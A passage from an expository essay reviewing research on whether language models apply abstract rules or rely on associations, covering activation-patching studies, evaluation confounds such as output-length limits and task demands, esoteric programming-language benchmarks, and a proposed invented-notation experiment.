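Both prompts have the same right answer, and their examples end in the same tokens. Only the role of the last token differs, because "iac" repeats the first token in one prompt and the second in the other. The researchers copied the values at the end of each example from the ABB run into the ABA run. If those values represented only the tokens "iac" and "ptest", copying them should change nothing. If they represented the role, the model should start to treat "ks ixe" as an ABB pattern and favour "ixe", which is wrong for both prompts.

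The score for each head measures this shift. If *L* is the raw score that the model gives a token before converting it into a probability, then

shift = [*L*(ixe) − *L*(ks)] after patching − [*L*(ixe) − *L*(ks)] before patching

If "ks" led by 6 before and by 4 afterwards, the shift would be 2, even though the model would still answer "ks".

The results pointed to three groups of heads. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads turn tokens into variables by comparing them with other tokens in the same example, so that "iac" becomes an A or a B. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads predict which variable comes next. In later layers, retrieval heads find and output the token that variable currently stands for.

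As this account predicts, Yang and colleagues found that the symbol abstraction heads attended mostly to the first token in ABA examples and to the second in ABB ones. Switching off the highest-scoring heads of any of the three kinds quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. Switching off low-scoring heads in the same layers had a similar effect only when almost all the heads in the model were off. A simple program trained to identify the pattern from the first two groups of heads on one set of tokens also identified it correctly on entirely different tokens more than 98% of the time.

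The three stages appeared in Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 models, but not clearly in the older GPT-2 models, which did badly on the task. They also appeared in analogies between strings of letters and in verbal analogies based on synonyms and antonyms. The verbal analogies often relied on different heads, so the stages aren't the work of one general-purpose reasoning module.

This is good evidence that a language model can represent a role separately from the token that fills it, which applying a rule requires. But the outputs of the first two groups of heads also carried some information about the particular tokens, so the separation may not be complete. The patterns were also very short, and the model had to infer them from examples, so following a stated dictionary may work differently.

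### Having a mechanism without using it

A model can fail a task even though it has the right mechanism. Wessel's *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* traced the same three stages and found them working long before a model had seen enough examples to be accurate. Patching in values from runs with more examples raised accuracy from 1% to 56% with no examples in the prompt, and from 17% to 88% with one. A low score on a new task may therefore mean that the prompt didn't activate the mechanism, rather than that the model lacks it.

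Conversely, a model can score well for the wrong reason. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small models from scratch on the ABA and ABB patterns. In some training sets, certain tokens appeared only as A and others only as B, so a model could succeed by learning which tokens belonged to which role. To test for abstract variables, they swapped the internal values for A and B and counted how often the model gave the answer that the other pattern required. This happened 98% of the time when any token could fill either role, but almost never when every token had a fixed role. Both kinds of model were almost perfect on ordinary test questions.

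Li and Webb then gave the tokens the opposite roles, which made them misleading symbols. Models that had learned fixed roles from a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed, while those trained on larger vocabularies succeeded. Variety in the training data made abstract processing more likely. Some models trained on small vocabularies first solved the task without abstract variables and developed them only after much more training. These models are much smaller than commercial ones, but the results show that the same accuracy can come from association or from abstraction.

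### Heads that respond to irrelevant content

In everyday reasoning, content seems to matter more. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 models short scenarios with two possible completions. In one, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets either warmer or colder. The intended answer is "colder", since the soup isn't on the stove. People got 71% of the scenarios right, and the kinds of scenario that were hard for people tended to be hard for the models too.

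Small changes in content had large effects. When the item on the table was coffee, 79% of people chose "colder", but when it was stew, fewer than 1% did. Such a low figure suggests that people read the stew question differently rather than failing to reason about it. They may have assumed that the stove was mentioned for a reason, as readers of the yellow prompt might assume that the colour was.

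The researchers then looked for the components responsible. For each scenario, they wrote three variants that changed something relevant, such as "north" to "south", and three that changed something irrelevant, such as a painting to a mountain. They patched values from each variant into the original run, one attention head at a time (the paper often calls the heads "neurons"). They classed a head as content-sensitive if it affected the answer more when the irrelevant content changed, and as abstraction-sensitive otherwise. The models had both kinds.

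Switching off the most content-sensitive attention heads in Google's Gemma 4 12B quickly made its answers less like people's, while switching off the most abstraction-sensitive heads had less effect than switching off random ones. The pattern held across 15 models. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that content-sensitive heads cause the human-like answers, and that both people and models rely heavily on pattern matching.

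The experiment shows that these heads matter, but the comparison needs a better control. Content-sensitive heads tend to be in earlier layers, where damage can disrupt everything that follows, and removing them also lowered the models' accuracy. The answers may have become less human-like partly because the models had become worse overall. Comparing content-sensitive heads with other heads in the same layers, as Yang and colleagues did, would help to separate this general damage from the specific effect of losing those heads. The inference from models to people is weaker still, because the two can reach similar answers through different processes.

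### Where harmless rewording breaks an answer

Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, used patching on errors in mathematics. They took 677 school maths problems and either replaced the characters' names or rewrote the numbers, for example changing "$5" to "5 dollars". Neither change affects the solution. They counted a flip when a model solved the original but not the reworded version:

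| Model | Flips, new names | Flips, rewritten numbers | Errors that patching corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 27.3% | 63.1% | 3 of 60 |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.5% | 43.8% | 43 of 60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.2% | 39.6% | 0 of 60 |

The flip rate leaves out problems that a model solved only after the rewording, so it overstates the net loss of accuracy. The flip rates for changes in number format also seem high. Mistral must have solved at least 63.1% of those original problems, then failed on that many after the format changed. If the new format also changed how models wrote their final answers, errors in reading those answers could account for some of the flips.

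Han and colleagues took 60 cases per model where rewording had flipped the answer. They copied the model's internal values at the changed words from the original run into the reworded one, one layer at a time. This often restored Llama's right answer but almost never Mistral's or Qwen's. They conclude that rewording disrupts Llama at a few points in the network and the other two models throughout it.

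Qwen's result is surprising, however, because patching all the changed words in an early layer should be almost the same as giving the model the original problem, which it had solved. "$5" and "5 dollars" can have different numbers of tokens, so the values may not have lined up. An unstable answer might also flip back after any disturbance, and copying values from an unrelated problem would show how often that happens. Even for Llama, the best repair method, which added a fixed correction to the internal values, fixed only 27 of 222 errors.

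Changing a name shouldn't change the result of a calculation, so these flips show that irrelevant wording can affect an answer. But a flip rate doesn't measure whether the wrong answers reflect what the name suggests, so it can't show that the name's associations caused the flips.

### How much of each?

The internal evidence makes it hard to argue that language models only reason or only associate. The same model can contain heads that track abstract roles and heads that respond to irrelevant content, and even the heads that track roles retain some information about the specific tokens. The question may therefore be how much a model does of each, with a different answer for each model and task. Researchers can measure this by altering one process, leaving the other alone, and recording how much the model's answer changes. This is better than counting heads, since a few heads can have a large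 effect.

Outside researchers can't use patching on closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, because it requires access to a model's internal values. This matters because the best models may work differently. GPT-5.2 got 87% of Studdiford and Lupyan's scenarios right and resembled people less than weaker models did, but the researchers couldn't check whether it relied more on abstraction. Step deletion works on closed models, but only on the text they show. OpenAI provides only a summary of its reasoning models' chains of thought, so deleting a sentence from o4-mini's visible answer leaves its hidden reasoning untouched, and the model can generate new hidden reasoning before it replies.

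Long problems are hard to study even with open models. Yang and colleagues' prompts contained eight pattern tokens and a few separators, whereas QwQ-32B needed thousands of tokens for a Mystery Blocksworld puzzle. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that changing a single step in such reasoning often has no measurable effect, so it removes groups of steps instead. A chain of 100 steps has 4,950 pairs and many more groups of three or more, so researchers can test only a small fraction of them. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) uses internal features instead of steps. It identifies features that are active both when a model writes out its reasoning and when it answers directly, removes them while the model answers directly, and measures how far the answer's probability falls. This works only for problems that the model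 can also answer without written reasoning, which excludes many of the long ones.

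## Failures that the test causes

Wessel's patching experiment showed that a model can contain a working mechanism and still give wrong answers. A low score on invented notation is therefore weak evidence of leakage, or of an inability to reason, until the evaluator rules out causes in the test itself. For example, the replies may have hit a length limit, or the notation may be hard for everyone.

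### Competence and performance

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, approach the problem using the distinction between performance and competence from linguistics and psychology. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets the standard of success on a task. Competence is its capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats performs well without competence, and a student who panics may fail despite knowing the material. Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers studying language models apply the distinction almost entirely to good scores. Researchers suspect that a good score is the result of memorisation, but take a bad one as proof that the model lacks the ability.

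Millière and Rathkopf call this second habit auxiliary oversight because it means overlooking auxiliary factors, which lower performance but are conceptually independent of the ability under test. Without the requirement of independence, one could excuse any failure. In a test of whether a model can apply the rules of the notation, a length limit that cuts off its reply is an auxiliary factor, but an inability to look up what *brin* means is not, because looking up definitions is part of applying the rules.

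Developmental psychologists have long faced the same problem with children, who may fail a test because they misunderstand the question. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, use the psychologists' term "task demands" for challenges unrelated to the ability a test is meant to measure. Turning the sums in an arithmetic test into word problems changes the task demands, whereas using larger numbers makes the arithmetic itself harder.

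Researchers compared more and less demanding ways of asking the same question. In one problem, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the tempting answer is $3. In the demanding version, the model has to write the answer. In the easier version, the researchers only check whether the model gives "$1.50" a higher probability than "$3". Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 3%, the tempting one 2%, and the rest to other ways of starting a reply. It passes the easier version but will usually fail the demanding one.

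To test grammar, the researchers either asked models which of two sentences was more correct or compared the probabilities the models gave the sentences. One set had 650 pairs, and the researchers asked about each pair in both orders. In all four areas they studied, the more demanding method, which for grammar was asking the model, gave lower scores. They call this difference the demand gap, and it was largest in models with fewer parameters or less training. For example, a small model that scored 60% on the easier version and 20% on the demanding one would have a gap of 40 points, while a large model that scored 90% and 80% would have a gap of 10.

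The chair-and-coat comparison can suggest hidden ability where there is none, because guessing between two answers is right half the time, while guessing a price is almost never right. A model that knew nothing could therefore have a gap of 50 points. The grammar comparison doesn't have this problem, since both methods offer two options.

The finding means that invented notation may reduce a small model's accuracy more than a large one's, even if both can do the underlying sums. The model also has to look up symbols, copy them and write the answer back in the notation, and a small model has less capacity to spare for these steps.

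Millière and Rathkopf describe two further kinds of auxiliary factor. One is a limit on how much a model can compute before it answers. Their example is an experimental model that can repeat its internal calculations a variable number of times. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone making lamps from glow sticks in jars, who "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". With few repetitions it preferred "jars", and with more it preferred the correct answer, "glow sticks".

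Mechanisms can also interfere with each other. Small networks trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, can learn a general method while memorised answers still interfere with it. Their accuracy on new sums improves once the memorised answers fade.

Leakage could be interference of this kind. If a familiar meaning overrides a rule that the model could otherwise apply, the model gives the default answer. A default answer can therefore be good evidence of leakage but poor evidence that the model can't reason.

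### Replies that run out of room

A 256-token limit on replies accidentally created a large novelty gap in the Novel Operator Test. Under that limit, GPT-4o got 98% of the XOR problems at depth 5 right but only 44% of the ZENT problems, although ZENT is XOR under another name. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, its ZENT score rose to 100%. *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* reports false drops of 30 to 54 points from the shorter limit.

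GPT-4o's answers to ZENT problems at this depth average 357 tokens, with a standard deviation of 35, so the lower limit must have cut off nearly all of them. The scoring program still marked 44% as correct, which is close to chance, probably because it picked up a "True" or "False" from the unfinished working. A reader who saw only the scores would have concluded that the new name had made the model guess.

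A length limit is especially misleading in tests of unfamiliar notation because it affects the familiar and unfamiliar versions differently. Models write more when the notation is new, and invented names often take more tokens. *ALIAS* (2026) measured the second effect in specifications written in TLA+, a formal language for describing software behavior. Replacing the names with random strings raised the average length of a specification from 1,457 tokens to 1,630. With outputs limited to 1,024 new tokens, the share that were cut off rose from 16.9% to 18.7% for one model and from 13.5% to 16.9% for the other.

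The output limit didn't explain the result here, though. On the 43 of 90 tasks where no output was cut off in any condition, renaming still lowered accuracy by 9.8 points on tasks that the models hadn't trained on (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 16.3). These 43 tasks were shorter than average, so the figure may not hold for the other 47. The check is still worth copying, because it only requires identifying which replies are incomplete.

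Token counts don't show whether the tokens themselves are harder for a model to work with. Khouja and colleagues tried to test this with respelled puzzles, but the model they used failed most of the originals, so odd tokenisation may still cause part of many novelty gaps.

### Instructions and definitions

The way a prompt defines a symbol can matter as much as the symbol. The Novel Operator Test's researchers defined their four rarer operators in three ways: as a truth table, as a piece of code, and in ordinary English. GPT-4o's accuracy was:

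| Definition | One step | Two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Truth table | 100% | 72.5% |
| Code | 72% | 93.5% |
| Ordinary English | 89.5% | 76% |

A researcher who tested GPT-4o only on single steps would conclude that it has trouble with definitions in code, and one who tested it only on two steps would conclude the opposite, even though the rules are the same throughout. Claude Sonnet 4's scores varied much less. It scored 100% on single steps with every definition and between 90.5% and 100% on two steps.

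Instructions about how to answer can also cause failures. Examples are the same test's requirement to answer only "True" or "False", and the words "answer in one word" in some of De Leeuw and colleagues' sums.

### How much does harmless rewording cost?

Models also lose accuracy when the notation is familiar. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) changed eight popular benchmarks in ordinary English in ways that shouldn't affect the answers, such as adding typos, extra spaces or quotation marks around the prompt, or rephrasing the questions. Human and automatic checks found that 99.8% of the changed questions checked kept all the crucial information.

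The table shows how many points four of the models lost on the six multiple-choice benchmarks:

| Model | Typos and spacing | Characters around the prompt | Added context | Rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Each figure is the loss from the most damaging change of its kind, averaged over the benchmarks, so a typical typo lowers scores by less. Even so, if a study replaced familiar words with invented ones and found a novelty gap of six points, that gap would be no larger than the loss that misspelled English can cause in Claude Opus 4.5. A single change also altered the ranking of the models in 63% of cases, so it is risky to conclude from one prompt that one model leaks less than another.

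Romanou and colleagues also separate questions that are hard in every wording from questions whose result depends on the wording. They score each answer 1 or 0 and split the variance:

variance of all scores = variance between questions + average variance within a question

A model's brittleness is the share of the variance in its scores that comes from changes of wording. Suppose a model gets one question right in all four wordings and another right in two of four. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer 0, the variance of all eight scores is 0.1875. The difference between the two questions accounts for 0.0625 of this and changes of wording for 0.125, so the brittleness is 67%.

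For some models, wording accounted for up to half of the variance. However, the researchers ran each prompt only once, so answers that would have varied even with the same wording count as brittleness, and they describe the wording component as an upper limit. The share can also be high for a very accurate model, because if there are almost no questions it always gets wrong, most of its errors will come from questions it sometimes gets right.

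The same approach would work for invented notation. Running every problem several times in each of several sets of neutral symbols would show whether new symbols lower performance by more than the ordinary variation between wordings and between runs.

### Comparisons with people

Some notation is hard for anyone, and only a human baseline can show how hard. Respelling the easy puzzles, for example, hurt people's performance about as much as the reasoning models'. Without Khouja and colleagues' trial with people, the models' whole loss would have looked like a weakness of models.

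A human baseline can also mislead if people and models take the test under different conditions. Millière and Rathkopf describe an example from grammar. Lakretz and colleagues (2022) found that people did better than language models on sentences with nested clauses, where a verb must agree with a noun many words earlier. But the people had been given instructions, training and feedback, while the models were given only the test sentences. When Lampinen (2023) gave models a prompt with a few examples, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences more deeply nested than any the people were given.

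The mismatch can also favour models, because a model has the prompt's definitions available at every step, while a person working from memory may forget one. A fair comparison would let people keep the definitions in front of them and work on paper.

### Letter strings in a scrambled alphabet

The longest-running dispute over a failure of this kind is about analogies between strings of letters. For example, if ABC becomes ABE, then MNO becomes MNQ, because the last letter moves two places along the alphabet. Webb and colleagues (2023) reported that language models matched or beat the average person on several kinds of new analogy problem, including this one. They took this as evidence that the ability to reason by analogy had emerged in the models.

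Hodel and West (2023) replied that GPT-3 failed on simple variations that people could still solve, including problems with altered alphabets. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) then tested models with scrambled alphabets and alphabets of unfamiliar symbols. The models' accuracy fell, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy.

Suppose a model is told in the prompt that the alphabet begins *h q c v r m t d*, and is asked what *v r m* becomes if *h q c* becomes *h q r*. In this order, *r* comes two places after *c*, and *d* comes two places after *m*, so the answer is *v r d*.

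Webb and colleagues (2024) replied that the scrambled version also tests counting. To find the letter two places after *m*, a model has to count positions in an unfamiliar list, which language models of the time did badly. GPT-4 could solve the scrambled problems when it could write and run code to do the counting. By this account, it could already work out the analogy and had failed at the counting.

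Millière and Rathkopf mostly agree with this reply. They point out that people also have to keep count but can look back at the printed alphabet, so the same demand may hardly affect them.

The reply clearly satisfies the first condition for an auxiliary factor, since performance improved once code did the counting. The two sides still disagree about the second condition. Webb and colleagues treat counting as separate from seeing how two strings correspond. The critics can answer that an analogy between ordered strings is partly about order, and that a person who grasps it doesn't need a computer to continue. They can also still make the narrower claim that, without tools, those models were less flexible than people. The code result doesn't contradict that claim, and the original claim was about the models' own abilities.

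The wrong answers could help decide whether counting was the obstacle. In the example above, a model that miscounts by one will probably answer *v r t*. A model that applies the right rule to the ordinary alphabet will answer *v r o*, the default answer, which would point to leakage. One could also ask for the letter two places after *m* without any analogy. If a model fails this as often as it fails the full problem, those failures are weak evidence about its ability to reason by analogy. Letting the model number the letters in a chain of thought would be a better control than giving it code, because it would still do the counting itself.

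### Obscure programming languages

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) is a larger test of the same problem in programming. Five models tried to solve 80 short problems in each of five esoteric languages, which are designed as jokes or puzzles rather than for practical use. Programs in Shakespeare look like plays, and programs in Whitespace consist of spaces, tabs and line breaks. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. Scores in the esoteric languages ranged from 0% to 11.2%, and models given a single prompt solved only problems from the easiest of four levels.

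Brainfuck illustrates how hard the models' task was. It has a row of cells that each hold a number from 0 to 255, a pointer to one of them, and eight commands. The program `[->+<]` moves the value of a cell into an empty one on its right. It subtracts 1, steps right, adds 1 and steps back, and repeats this until the first cell is empty. The language has no variables and no command to read or print a whole number, so a program receives the digit "5" as its character code, 53. Even adding two numbers typed by a user takes a long program.

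The prompt included documentation for the language, so in principle a model could solve the problems by applying stated rules. GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, solved 2.5% of the Brainfuck problems from a single prompt. Adding three worked examples left its score at 2.5%. When it could revise its program up to five times after seeing the interpreter's output and error messages, it solved 6.2%. (An interpreter is the software that runs a program.)

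The early abstract of *EsoLang-Bench* says high scores on ordinary coding tests are increasingly due to "memorization rather than genuine reasoning", and contrasts 85–95% on standard benchmarks with 0–11% on "equivalent" tasks in esoteric languages. The revised abstract instead compares results on the same 80 problems in Python and in the esoteric languages, which is a much better comparison. It drops the statement about memorisation and describes the benchmark as a test of how well models carry their problem-solving over to unfamiliar languages, though the paper's title still refers to evaluating "genuine reasoning". It also replaces the early estimate that these languages have 1,000 to 100,000 times less training data than Python with a measurable figure, 340 to over 60,000 times fewer public GitHub repositories.

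The revision also mentions "hard-by-design primitives" as part of what makes the languages unfamiliar, but difficulty and unfamiliarity are different causes of failure. A model that solves the same problem in Python knows a suitable algorithm, but writing that algorithm in Brainfuck might still be hard for someone who knew Brainfuck well. The study had no human participants to provide a baseline.

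Sharma and Chopra respond to this objection by pointing to much harder things AI has done, such as solving olympiad problems and improving known algorithms. They argue that because difficulty alone doesn't reduce models to single-digit scores on those tasks, the scarcity of training data must be the main factor here. But a model that succeeds at one hard task can still find another hard, just as a prize-winning mathematician might make a mistake in a string of several thousand Brainfuck commands. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that a causal test would need an invented language whose difficulty stays fixed while the amount of training on it varies.

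### A score of zero in Whitespace

No model solved any problem in Whitespace, and Sharma and Chopra checked whether tokenisation was the cause. They found that the models' tokenisers have separate tokens for spaces, tabs and line breaks and can reproduce a correct program exactly, so the models could in principle write one. The check doesn't measure how easily a model can keep track of its position in a long sequence of invisible characters.

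The models usually failed earlier than that because they added visible text, such as an English introduction, even when told not to. Sharma and Chopra report that the interpreter rejects a program at the first visible character. In the usual definition of Whitespace, however, visible characters are comments, and the group said in its later instructions that the language ignores them. If the interpreter in the first study did reject them, it enforced a rule that Whitespace doesn't have. Some programs would still have failed if the interpreter had ignored visible characters, because it would have read the spaces in an English introduction as commands.

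### The same model with tools

In June 2026, the group published a second study, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026), with a very different result. It used the same problems in four of the five languages, leaving out Unlambda because its interpreter was slow. This time the models worked as agents that could edit files, run programs any number of times, and submit up to three solutions per problem for grading. They did the problems in order and could reuse their earlier work. GPT-5.4 averaged 99.7%.

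The strongest agents usually wrote Python programs to generate the Brainfuck rather than writing it by hand. The prompt hadn't suggested this strategy, which is called metaprogramming. For one of the easy problems, adding two numbers, Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote a 1,884-character program by hand, which failed. It then wrote a generator, which produced a working program of 24,500 characters. The generator let Opus name cells and reuse code for arithmetic instead of tracking the pointer through thousands of symbols.

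The researchers also ran a version in which agents had to write the language directly. GPT-5.4's Brainfuck scores from the two studies were:

| Conditions | Problems solved (of 80) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt, no tools | 2 | 2.5% |
| Up to five attempts with interpreter feedback | 5 | 6.2% |
| Agent with tools, writing Brainfuck directly | 29 | 36.3% |
| Agent with tools, generator programs allowed | 79 | 98.8% |

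Brainfuck is equally rare in the training data in all four rows, so its rarity can't explain the differences between them. GPT-5.4 gained 50 of its 80 problems from the last step alone. Under the first conditions, it evidently lacked mainly a workable way to produce a long and fragile program.

The size of the last step is less certain. According to the main text, the researchers held everything else fixed, but according to the appendix, they also removed the agents' access to the command line. An agent that could still run scripts to check its work, but not to generate Brainfuck, might have solved more than 29.

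The scores in the second study also don't follow the scarcity of the languages. By GitHub's labels, Brainfuck has 2,028 public repositories, Whitespace 125, Befunge-98 86 and Shakespeare 11. Five of the six agents had their lowest score, or tied for their lowest, on Brainfuck, which should have been the easiest if scarcity were the main obstacle. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 15% of the problems in Brainfuck and all of them in Whitespace, where every model had scored zero in the first study. The second study gives inconsistent accounts of how agents managed this, describing Whitespace solutions as often short enough to write directly, but also as something that only a generator script can produce reliably.

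Not every failure disappeared with better conditions. The researchers gave three weaker agents written advice based on the successful strategy, or the advice together with a library of Python helper functions that contained no solutions. These are the numbers of Brainfuck problems solved:

| Agent | No help | Advice | Advice and library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 |
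| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |

Sonnet's original score considerably understated its ability, since it could solve most of the problems once it had a library of working code. The advice alone made no difference, so Sonnet had lacked the code rather than the idea. Haiku still solved only seven problems with the same library, and running its programs more often didn't help. A failure that persists after the likely obstacles are removed is much better evidence of a real limit, although Haiku's limit could lie in using the library.

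The early abstract described the benchmark as imitating how people learn a language, from documentation, feedback and experiment. Allowing five attempts at a program imitated this only weakly. When the same GPT-5.4 could run unlimited experiments and save the results, it did almost exactly what the abstract described.

### Does a translation count?

One could object that GPT-5.4 solved the problems in Python and just converted the solutions. If so, the 98.8% measures its skill in a familiar language, and the 2.5% is still the fair measure of how well it handles an unfamiliar one.

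However, the conversion required more than mechanical work, because the agent had to write the converter. A generator works only if the agent has correctly represented what each Brainfuck command does, where the pointer is, and what happens when a cell goes past 255. This is a fairly demanding form of rule application, because the same rules have to produce correct programs for dozens of problems. Python wasn't essential, since GPT-5.4 solved 77 problems with generators in JavaScript and 79 with generators in Rust.

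Programmers seldom write machine code by hand either, and nobody concludes that they can't reason about computers. Millière and Rathkopf call it mechanistic chauvinism to dismiss a model's ability because its method differs from a human one. Rejecting generators would be even stranger, because a human expert given 80 Brainfuck problems would very likely write one too.

The objection applies more strongly to what the agent did with the interpreter. An agent can correct a generator by trial and error until the output is right, without being able to predict what a given Brainfuck program will do. The agent may also have remembered how others generate Brainfuck, because such generators exist and the language is rare but public. Sharma and colleagues do not claim that the languages are new to the models.

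Part of the disagreement is about what the test measures. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) distinguish the abilities of a bare model from those of the system it forms with its tools, and note that studies often use the same word for different things. They compare this with a view of the human mind on which a notebook that someone reliably consults is part of that person's thinking. On that view, the 98.8% belongs to the agent as a whole. The 2.5% is also a valid measurement of what the model can write in one reply without running anything.

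Neither number settles whether leakage occurred. The familiar meanings of Brainfuck's symbols, such as plus for addition, mostly match what the commands do, and the benchmark doesn't count errors that those meanings would predict. One could test whether an agent follows the documentation or a remembered recipe by changing a rule, such as making cells return to zero after 99 instead of 255, and checking whether the agent's generator changes accordingly.

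## Designing a test that could prove either side wrong

Changing a rule of Brainfuck would make a fair test because one result would count against those who suspect the model remembered a recipe, and the other against those who credit the documentation. A claim is falsifiable if some possible result would refute it, whereas a claim that fits every result gives no reason to expect one over another.

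A wrong sum in a private notation can come from leakage, from weak rule application, from a notation that is hard for other reasons, or from chance. Each explanation rules out certain results, but one can only look for them if the model does the same sums in more than one notation:

| Supposed sole cause of the errors | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|
| Leakage: the words' familiar meanings interfere | The model does equally well when the same words no longer form a question, and gives the default answer no more often than chance predicts |
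| Weak rule application: the model can't reliably look up a row of symbols and add | The model gets nearly all the sums right in neutral symbols, which need the same look-ups |
| Hard notation: the symbols are difficult to read or copy, whatever they mean | Accuracy differs between two arrangements of the same words |
| Chance: answers vary from run to run | The same difference appears again with new sums |

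Several causes may act together, and then the aim is to estimate how many errors each one produces.

### Claims that no result could refute

The claim that models "only match patterns" can be tested, but not if its defenders count every failure as confirmation and attribute every success to training data that nobody can inspect. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, come close to this. They argue that models generate text from learned associations and make no real inferences. To the objection that models sometimes beat people on reasoning tests, they reply that a model may have been trained on many similar examples and may fail if the format changes slightly. They also say that a future model with a built-in engine for inferring explanations "would only reinforce our point", since today's models would have needed the addition.

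Their thesis is mainly about the process inside current models, so test scores may not be able to refute it. But they do make one risky prediction, that people can adapt to a puzzle with a twist unlike any training example while a model may fail. Testing it requires puzzles that can't have been in the training data, which a researcher can easily make by writing sums in a private notation. The researcher can assign 12 words to the ten digits, plus and equals in 12! = 479,001,600 ways, and can draw a new assignment at random for every sum.

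The model surely learned the general method, substituting and then adding, from its training text, as schoolchildren learn it from exercises. A defender could still call this pattern matching, but if using a learned method counts as pattern matching, the claim no longer distinguishes models from people. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*: if patterns can have any level of abstraction, essentially everything in their study is pattern matching.

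They therefore tested a narrower hypothesis, that surface regularities, such as which tokens tend to occur together, fully explain a model's behaviour. They described invented languages to five models without giving any examples. In one experiment, two prompts listed the same letter pairs, which are rare in English. One prompt asked for an ordinary English story, and the other presented the pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it. If models echoed their prompts, the rare pairs should have been about equally common in both stories. For GPT-4o, they made up a median of 0.2% of all letter pairs in the English stories and 57% in the invented-language stories. The test could have supported echoing, so this result is good evidence against it.

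Their overall conclusion is harder to refute because they claim only that models sometimes follow the meaning of an instruction. Failures don't contradict that claim, even in the hardest task, a translation into digits and punctuation marks, where two of the five models had a median similarity of zero to the right answer. The argument is sound against the hypothesis that models never follow the meaning of an instruction, but it can't support the stronger claim that models apply rules reliably, because failures do count against that.

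Defenders of the stronger claim can protect it by blaming every failure on the test. Millière and Rathkopf treat success and failure alike as "only defeasible evidence", which further evidence can overturn. To keep the claim testable, anyone who blames a flaw in the test should predict what will happen when it is fixed, and reject that explanation if the prediction is wrong. For example, if a length limit caused the errors, lifting it should remove them, as it did for GPT-4o on ZENT.

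### One sum in five notations

The experiment by De Leeuw and colleagues needs only a few changes to separate the four explanations. Here is the sum 854 + 936 in five conditions:

| Condition | How the sum appears |
|---|---|
| Ordinary digits | 8 5 4 + 9 3 6 = |
| Neutral strings | vurk tasp golb nirf dwem plig sulb keft |
| Unrelated words | and green roof was the engine take ? |
| Question | how many legs does a spider have ? |
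| Reassigned words | legs a does have many how spider ? |

In the last four conditions, the prompt begins with a dictionary. For the question, "how" means 8, "many" means 5, "does" means plus, and the question mark means equals. The right answer is 1,790 and the default answer is eight. The prompt asks for the answer in ordinary digits, so the model doesn't have to translate it back. It also states that the words have only the meanings the dictionary gives them. Without that sentence, a model that answered "eight" might just have chosen another reasonable reading of the prompt. For the same reason, the question shouldn't contain an instruction such as "answer in one word".

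Ordinary digits test whether the model can add. Neutral strings introduce both the look-ups and the strange symbols. Unrelated words bring back familiar vocabulary. In this example, they also match the question's punctuation and, roughly, its types of word, unlike the unrelated words De Leeuw and colleagues used. The last two conditions use the same words, so any difference between them must come from the arrangement.

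A capable model may be able to unscramble the reassigned words and recover the question about spiders' legs. Researchers can check by giving the model that string without a dictionary. If it answers "eight", the question is still recognizable. Researchers can then pool the words of several questions and redistribute them so that every word stays in the test but no sum contains all the words of one question.

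Number words should also keep their places or stay out of the test. In De Leeuw and colleagues' sentence about the capital of France, "one" stands for 1, its ordinary meaning, so reassigning it would remove a helpful symbol as well as the question.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) recommends separately measuring each skill a task needs. In this test, that means also asking the model what "vurk" stands for, without giving it a sum. A model that often gets this wrong has trouble looking things up, so its wrong sums reveal little about its arithmetic.

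### Separating novelty from leakage

If *A* is the percentage of correct answers in a condition, the two main effects are

cost of novelty = *A*(ordinary digits) − *A*(neutral strings)

leakage effect = *A*(reassigned words) − *A*(question)

The effect of novelty is a novelty gap, which includes the effect of the extra work of looking up symbols. The leakage effect avoids this problem because both of its conditions require the same look-ups.

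Suppose two models do 200 sums in each condition. The models and all the numbers are invented:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary digits | 99% | 99% |
| Neutral strings | 92% | 80% |
| Unrelated words | 91% | 81% |
| Reassigned words | 90% | 80% |
| Question | 80% | 80% |
| Cost of novelty | 7 points | 19 points |
| Leakage effect | 10 points | 0 points |

Researchers who compared only ordinary digits with questions would find a 19-point gap for both models and might attribute both gaps to leakage. The other conditions show that Y's score drops 19 points when it has to use a dictionary, even if the symbols mean nothing. That drop comes from weak rule application or difficult notation, and the separate look-up questions would help determine which.

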